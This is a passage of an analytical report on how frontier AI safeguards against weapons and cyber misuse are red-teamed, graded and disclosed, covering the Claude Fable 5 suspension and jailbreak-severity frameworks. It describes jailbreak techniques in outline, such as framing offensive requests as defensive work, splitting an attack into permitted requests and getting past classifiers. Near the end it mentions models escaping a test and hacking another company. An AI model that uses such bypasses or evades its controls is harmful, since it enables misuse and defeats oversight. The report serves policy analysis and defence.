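Timm and colleagues describe this figure as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is a lower bound only on the average cost. At a success rate of three in 1,000, an attacker has about one chance in four of succeeding within the first 100 combinations, at less than a third of that cost. The bound also depends on how many combinations the team tried. If it had tried 10,000 and failed, the same rule would have given a figure about ten times as high for the same model. The figure is $14,200 both for biology on Grok 4.5 and for every domain on Claude Fable 5 because the team stopped searching at the same point, so it cannot be used to rank models on which every attempt failed.

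The estimates assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but no particular skill. Expertise makes success much more likely. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert combinations were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. The cost estimates also depend on the method used. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. In the single-attacker estimates, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains that broke, at $206, probably because many of the successes resembled one another.

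FAR.AI also wrote in the post that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. This overstates the result, because $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak for biology.

### Why other tests give such different numbers

Nine months earlier, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) had reported much more alarming figures. The researchers, at the company Enkrypt AI, tested ten models with 200 prompts of their own and 180 from an existing benchmark, asking directly and then using two attacks of increasing sophistication. On their own prompts, the median success rate across the models was 33.8 percent for direct requests, 51.5 percent for the simpler attack and 86 percent for the stronger one. Claude Opus 4 was the most resistant, with success rates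 of 2 to 28 percent depending on the attack and the prompts, while a small model from Mistral was the least, at 89 to 96 percent.

These are percentages of individual answers that human raters judged unsafe. Kumar and colleagues wrote prompts to draw out concerning answers without complete operational information, so an unsafe answer may not be much use to somebody building a weapon. The responses to direct requests suggest that Enkrypt's questions differ considerably from FAR.AI's. The typical model answered a third of Enkrypt's questions without any attack, while the four models in FAR.AI's test refused almost everything until somebody attacked them.

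In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the networking company Cisco ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks against 15 models. Between 7.89 and 88.3 percent succeeded, depending on the model. Most models were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single prompts. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19 percent of single prompts and 11.16 percent of multi-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 2.74 and 24.68 percent against GPT-5.4. Amazon's three models were less vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single prompts. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn success rate from 88.3 to 43.47 percent.

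The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* presents the range of 8 to 88 percent as a result about biological weapons, but the range covers harms of every kind, including hate speech and profanity. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, which is more relevant but gives no success rate. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the content filters of a finished product. Since Anthropic's case for ASL-3 rests mainly on its classifiers, Cisco's percentages are not evidence for or against that case.

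| | What counts as one success | Harms | Safeguards tested | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | A combination that works on at least 75 percent of a domain's requests | Mass-casualty weapons, cyber | The service as customers get it | 0 to 385 universal jailbreaks |
| Kumar and colleagues | One answer rated unsafe | CBRN weapons and explosives | Models reached through an API | 2 to 96 percent |
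| Conley and Chang | One conversation-long attack that reaches its goal | General | The model without product filters | 7.89 to 88.3 percent |

None of these measures can be converted into another, as two hypothetical models show. A model that answers 70 percent of requests under every attack would score very badly in Enkrypt's test but have no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's. A second model blocks 1,499 combinations and fails against one. Its average attack success rate would be close to zero, but anyone who knew that one combination could use it repeatedly. Both models would be dangerous if someone used them for a weapons project that needs dozens of answers.

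FAR.AI's threshold is also stricter than Anthropic's. In 2025 Anthropic was mainly worried about any jailbreak that works on most questions in a domain, so one that works on 60 percent would count for Anthropic but not on FAR.AI's leaderboard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them.

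The newest public results use yet another measure, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record kept by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, reported success rates of 2.9 percent for biological weapons and 1.4 percent for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 6.2 and 5.7 percent. If attempts were independent, a rate of 2.9 percent would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 24 tries. That is little effort for one answer, but the rate does not show how hard it would be to get dozens of good ones.

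### Chemical answers and biological safeguards

An early dispute over Claude was mainly about which weapons the safeguards were supposed to cover. After Anthropic activated ASL-3, a red team announced that it had bypassed the protections and obtained instructions for making sarin. Critics continued to cite this as evidence that ASL-3 had failed. Defenders answered that sarin is a chemical weapon, and that a footnote in Anthropic's announcement limited the new safeguards to biological ones. The red team agreed that it had missed the footnote.

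They then attacked the biological safeguards and found a general way to bypass those too. This took them about 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the vulnerability after they reported it.

The defenders were right about what Anthropic had claimed, but it is less clear whether the claim was broad enough to satisfy Anthropic's own policy. The ASL-3 threshold covers all CBRN weapons, so a reader of the policy alone would expect the main defence to cover nerve agents. Under Anthropic's looser reading, the defence only had to obstruct the most likely routes to catastrophe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained that it puts biology first because a pathogen could cause a pandemic, whereas a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. These priorities are reasonable, but they mean that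 in 2025 Anthropic declared a CBRN standard met when its strongest layer of safeguards covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds.

The gap has since narrowed in practice. When FAR.AI sent its requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system rejected all of them before the model answered, in biology, chemistry and the other three domains. Blocking requests this broadly inconveniences harmless users. Gleave said he was moved from Fable 5 to a weaker model for asking how sake ferments, and The Next Web reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

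### Whether hours of work are an obstacle

One critic in that dispute made an argument that does not depend on sarin. He estimated that about ten hours of effort would jailbreak practically any model. He thought a ten-hour obstacle might well satisfy the wording of ASL-3 but would barely inconvenience anyone serious about a biological weapon, who must expect to spend months on it. On his figures he is plainly right, and the conclusion would not change much at 40 hours, the time the biological bypass took.

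Defenders replied that biology is harder than chemistry and that the classifiers of 2026 are much better than the first ones. They also argued that a professional red-teamer has advantages that a would-be terrorist lacks, such as experience and no fear of the police. An amateur who gets a plausible protocol from the model may not be able to tell whether it would work, they said, and may collect several wrong ones along the way. They added that someone who sends hundreds of probing messages is easier to notice than someone who sends one. One defender nevertheless conceded that Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks makes less sense against a group with its own jailbreaker, who could find a separate jailbreak for each question.

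Anthropic's February 2026 risk report supports some of these replies and weakens others. The company had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for its ASL-3 classifiers since May 2025, a better result than its forecast that one would be available on up to a fifth of days. Over 100 people a month had been trying to break the classifiers for a bounty that had risen to as much as $45,000. They and other testers had found some private jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest. Many of these exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also fix others that nobody has reported.

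However, the problems "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and Anthropic did not say how long. Its search of private forums found nothing, but it could not tell whether there was nothing to find or it had failed to get access. The report also weakens the point about being noticed, since by February Anthropic had "de-emphasized" its slower checks of past traffic because the results were not actionable enough.

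Anthropic was also reassured by limited tests in which most jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse. Gleave described an ETH Zurich experiment in which jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 percent, but also newer work by Anthropic's own researchers in which the loss nearly vanished for the most capable models. He and his colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

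The best evidence for Anthropic's side is that its safeguards now take longer to break. By July 2026 Gleave thought a determined expert would need weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a low-compute first check on all traffic that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. At the time of writing, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. Gleave had spent a decade on attacks of this kind, mostly convinced that defending against them was an unsolvable problem. He now believes defenders have the advantage where an attacker needs detailed help over many turns, because the attacker must keep the model complying for a long time without triggering any monitor.

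The people ASL-3 is about may have no skill at jailbreaking, so needing weeks of expert work is a real obstacle for them. It is much less of an obstacle for a group that can recruit or hire an expert. Anthropic considers a black-market purchase unlikely because the seller would have to find buyers who never report the jailbreak for the bounty. That is plausible, but red-teaming can't test it because it is a claim about how criminals behave. Attackers can also use a different model. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading model whose weights are public.

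Anthropic disclosed a different weakness in its next risk report, published in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractor chats had gone without the blocking classifiers for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that it revised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Outside attackers could hardly have found this gap, because they test the service that customers use and can only show how strong the filters are where the filters are running.

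### When a successful attack refutes a determination

Anthropic claimed only that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract dangerous answers from Claude. The sarin instructions do not refute this limited claim. A single dangerous answer about biological weapons would not refute it either, unless that answer were enough to make a weapon.

The 40-hour bypass comes much closer because it concerned biology, worked in a range of settings, and was found by people with no inside access. Anthropic can still answer that its case allowed for occasional private jailbreaks and relied on repairing them, as it did here. It had also judged the protection adequate after its public challenge, where a full bypass took a similar number of hours. A critic who takes "robust to persistent attempts" in its ordinary sense will reply that a week's work is a persistent attempt and that this one succeeded.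 The standard doesn't specify how many hours of effort safeguards must withstand, so both sides can accept the same facts about the attack and still disagree.

Some results would count against the determination even on Anthropic's reading. One is a universal biology jailbreak that anyone can find online, leaves the answers accurate, and keeps working for weeks. Another is a demonstration that people without jailbreaking experience can regularly find their own jailbreaks. To make either case, a critic would need to have specialists check the answers, which FAR.AI did not do, and to document when the jailbreak appeared and stopped working.

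FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would refute a claim that either model resists persistent misuse in chemistry, but it is less clear that they contradict anything the developers promised. For example, a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of FAR.AI's chemical requests makes xAI's one-in-20 target seem irrelevant, but it does not show that xAI missed that target on its own questions.

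A failed attack is also evidence, but only about the version attacked. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic has since addressed, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, soon after Anthropic restored access, and did not break its safeguards. That result does not show that the version released in June would have passed.

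## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over grading jailbreaks

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its public release. Amazon had told officials that its researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic did not deny that the method worked, but it disagreed with the government about how serious it was, and there was no accepted way to measure that.

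The dispute concerned Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which ASL-3 does not require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model separates the ASL-3 classifiers, which block help with chemical and biological weapons, from a newer set that covers cybersecurity and several other topics. But Anthropic defends both sets with much the same argument. It accepts that people will find narrow jailbreaks, tries to make universal ones very hard to find, and relies on monitoring and quick repair for the rest. A government that rejects this argument for cyberattacks might also reject it for chemical and biological weapons.

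### What Anthropic claimed at the release

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, went to the general public.

In a test on the Firefox browser, the model without those safeguards wrote a full working exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to attack, in 88.4 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier public model, did so in 8.8 percent of attempts. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 did.

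Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but its evidence was mixed. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of test tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8. A public bounty run with Gray Swan drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks, but no universal jailbreak. However, the participants were attacking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and they had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

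The UK AI Security Institute got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that drew answers to individual questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic published these findings in the system card at launch, so its readers knew then that partial jailbreaks existed.

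### The directive of 12 June

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said nobody had mentioned such a threat before. The official's account is hard to reconcile with those of the other two sources.

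The directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, used a script to try the model about once a minute and found that the model stopped working at 9:59 p.m. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

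Amazon has not published its findings. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed them, gives the fullest description in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it gave much the same information when the researchers framed the task as ordinary defensive work. They then turned its output into test scripts by hand, in several steps.

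### Whether the bypass was serious

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's case the next day. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Another source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

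Sacks was answering Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

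Sacks asked whether the jailbreak had breached the barrier between the public and Mythos, while Anthropic asked what capabilities it had exposed. The evidence supports Anthropic by its own measure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

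This comparison is limited because code with known or planted flaws can show that a technique works, but is a poor test of how much capability the technique can unlock. The barrier exists to stop people from finding flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose" any such ability, but that statement describes the results Amazon's researchers got, and Anthropic reported no attempt to use the technique on harder targets.

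Anthropic's first statement also understated the problem. The company did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It also wrote on 12 June that nobody had shown it a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result, which is hard to reconcile with the British testers' progress through several steps of an attack. Perhaps it meant that the testers had obtained nothing they could not have got from other models, but the testers' findings that it published do not cover that.

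The government's case has larger gaps, because officials have published no evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos's special abilities. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That is a reason to guard Mythos closely, but it isn't evidence of what the bypass unlocked. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Actual misuse would have been a much stronger reason to act, but according to Nolan it was unclear what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

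Sacks seems to be right that Anthropic would not withdraw the model, but the charge that it would not fix the flaw is less fair. If Anthropic really had only 90 minutes, it could not have trained and tested a new classifier, though it could have switched the model off while it worked on one.

### Moussouris and the security profession

Moussouris founded Luta Security, helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She thought the requests had succeeded because they were defensive. Programmers need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and check that it works. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders.

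Kahn (2026), the AI editor of Fortune, pointed out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in somebody else's code. Moussouris argued that defenders gain more from this help than attackers do, but she did not claim that it was useless to attackers.

Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, although her experience is hard to dispute. An unnamed source quoted by Axios, whom Kahn cites, objected instead that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she read the findings correctly.

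About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good" at either. Their support is weaker evidence because, by Moussouris's account, her colleagues had not read Amazon's findings. Anthropic's Firefox results suggest that the signatories understated the model's advantage in writing exploits. They had a stronger case in saying that several other models could give the particular help Amazon had obtained.

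### Amazon as investor, host and accuser

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) calls Amazon Anthropic's largest outside investor and says Amazon reported the bypass to the Commerce Department rather than directly to Anthropic. Kahn, writing earlier, found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. It is also unclear who started the testing. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

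Amazon had conflicting interests. As an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose money if the government shut down the company's best product, so it had a reason not to raise a trivial complaint. But it also had reasons to complain, because it hosts software for companies and public agencies that a cyberattack could hit, and it develops AI models that compete with Claude. Its motives matter less than its evidence, which Anthropic has largely confirmed. If Amazon did go to the government first, it departed from normal practice in software security, where the developer gets time to fix a flaw before others hear of it.

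### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the findings, then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had prompted the ban.

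The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. OpenAI was also affected, limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in late June at the government's request, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

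If Moussouris meant that nobody could block the technique, the new classifier shows she was wrong. She was right about the drawback of blocking it, and Anthropic soon changed course. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says that all users may now search source code for flaws and have the model write inputs that demonstrate a flaw. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need those searches because they often lack the source code. Less than three months after the government stopped Fable 5 over help of this kind, Anthropic was openly offering such help in a more capable model. That supports the view that the help was routine, although the judgement is again Anthropic's own.

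### What carries over to the weapons safeguards

The argument that a narrow jailbreak does little harm is stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Building a biological weapon takes dozens of good answers from a model, as Anthropic argued for ASL-3, but one answer can be enough for a serious cyberattack if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Officials could therefore reject the argument for Fable 5 and still accept it for ASL-3.

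Another part of Anthropic's defence applies equally to both. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers gets answers to requests in this margin, not to the dangerous ones. To show danger, a critic has to show that the answer was worth blocking, not only that a normally blocked request got through.

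The margin annoys legitimate users, so a company is always under pressure to shrink it. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that passes about 85 percent fewer biology queries to a weaker model. If most of this reduction came from more accurate classifiers, little protection was lost, but if it came from narrowing the margin, a future bypass would be more likely to reach something dangerous.

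### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale was intended to give developers and governments a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

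While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had proposed a rival scale in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The two overlap considerably:

| CJS criterion | Scores high if | Scores low if | Nearest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts | Widely available tools, including other models, can do the same | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is |
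| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works almost at once, with little skill in using AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | None |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Diffusion: how many people can get or reproduce it |
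| None | | | Depth: whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long autonomous task |

To grade a jailbreak, the assessor scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, grading stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may not lower that level but may raise it, for instance if no repair is possible soon or if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

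Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would score high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic's test results imply that Amazon's bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models. It would therefore rate CJS-0 on this scale, however easy it was to use, so the order of the scale's steps settles the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. That order is sensible for cybersecurity, since blocking help that every rival model gives would mostly hurt defenders.

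Grading jailbreaks against what other models already provide would work less well for weapons than for cyber. The ASL-3 threshold uses a fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023. With a moving baseline, one careless company could lower the scores of weapons jailbreaks found in every other company's models. A chemical jailbreak of Claude might be scored as adding no risk because FAR.AI had already found several in Grok and Gemini, even though it gave an attacker one more source of help. The framework covers only cyber, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, whose criticisms of jailbreak reporting are discussed below, want developers to coordinate on similar work for other catastrophic risks.

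CNAS and Anthropic disagree most about who should grade jailbreaks. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Anthropic wants a standard that governments can use too, but for now it grades reports about its own models. It had already done so in the week of the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker said he had jailbroken Fable 5 and that the company answered that it was not a real jailbreak.

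The system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much room this leaves for judgment. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the model and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into small requests that the policy allows, and in four of those they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, which would make the capability gain roughly zero, but it did not report testing this. It also did not give these findings a CJS level, and said only that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That leaves open whether there were any at the three lower levels.

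### Who can report a jailbreak, and to whom

Outsiders could check such grades if they knew how developers assign them and were free to discuss their findings. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), they usually lack both this information and this freedom. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they have relevant experience but are also interested parties.

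They found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving CBRN weapons, that route is a bug bounty programme, in which a researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit work to be graded against an unpublished rubric. Anthropic's terms forbid discussing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn others whose models it also works on.

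Developers have a good reason to withhold the prompts and dangerous answers from a biological jailbreak. If a working jailbreak became public before the repair, anyone could use it, and publishing even a repaired one in full could help people find another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object when companies also hide the fact that somebody broke the safeguards, how long it took or when the company fixed the problem. Their criticism is convincing, because hiding those facts mainly protects a company's reputation.

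The bounty's participants are best placed to confirm or dispute Anthropic's account of how its weapons classifiers have held up. They may not discuss their findings without Anthropic's permission, which limits the public evidence for ASL-3.

The cyber programme that Anthropic launched after the suspension is much more open than the CBRN bounty. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. The programme does not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down a model over a cyber jailbreak. The danger of the material is probably another reason, because security researchers routinely publish software flaws that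 have been repaired, but nobody routinely publishes instructions for weapons. That danger does not explain why the CBRN terms set no date or condition after which a researcher may describe a finding in outline.

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, where they have such programmes at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so Google relies on the reporting tools in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for legal complaints. Neither has a place to describe a jailbreak method or guarantees a response.

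They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic forecast that its own repairs would take from days to months, which partly supports each side. Google's reason counts against paying a bounty for each jailbreak as if it were an ordinary software bug, but it is a poor reason not to have an address for serious reports. If a repair will take months, the company needs to hear about the problem sooner.

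xAI does give researchers an email address for problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is his account alone, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him. Still, two months earlier the company had told the public that it relied on filters to block such help, and a person who reports that they have failed needs to know that somebody has read the message.

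Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silences. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. This explanation is speculative in xAI's case, and the incentive to stay silent is mixed, because an unanswered email also shows that the company received a warning.

Developers have a commercial incentive to grade jailbreaks leniently, because they advertise that their models withstand outside testing and have known since June that a jailbreak can take a product off the market. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the directive that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs.

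Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year. They also want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and warn governments and other affected developers at any time. *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it.

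In the longer run they would hand the grading to an independent clearinghouse. It would receive each report once, alert every affected developer, give them a limited time to fix the problem, and then publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long companies take to fix them. Their model is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

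## Complaints that OpenAI did not follow its own safety framework

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Critics who think a developer has broken its framework can now argue that it has also broken the law, whereas before they could do little more than publicise it. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company in July, critics said the models had reached a danger level at which OpenAI's framework required it to halt development.

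These complaints mostly concern safeguards against a model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its developer or escaping its controls, while ASL-3 covers theft and misuse. But OpenAI judges its protections against theft and misuse under the same framework, so the disputes also show how far SB 53 can hold a developer to its claims about theft and misuse safeguards.

### What SB 53 makes binding

The law requires large developers, defined as companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, to publish a framework, follow it, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks or their own compliance. Developers largely decide what their frameworks contain and may change them, but must publish any material change, with a reason, within 30 days.

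A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to the legislation summary site PolicyRisk, so the Midas Project cannot take an accusation to court itself.

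The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The committee analysis describes this as an exception to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore have a better defence against a claim that it made misleading statements than against a claim that it failed to follow the framework.

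Legislators also dropped the requirement that developers publicly disclose risk assessments of models used inside the company. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The first complaint against OpenAI was about this kind of internal use.

### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

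On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in this area if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

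A High rating for cyber triggers requirements for security and for safeguards against misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The dispute was over the misalignment safeguards. The framework calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" whenever a model rated High goes into "large-scale internal deployment".

OpenAI did not claim to have met this requirement. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company described a system that reviews its staff's use of Codex after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring cannot prevent harm, or stop a model from undermining other safeguards, well enough to support a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group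 makes its case by pointing to the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

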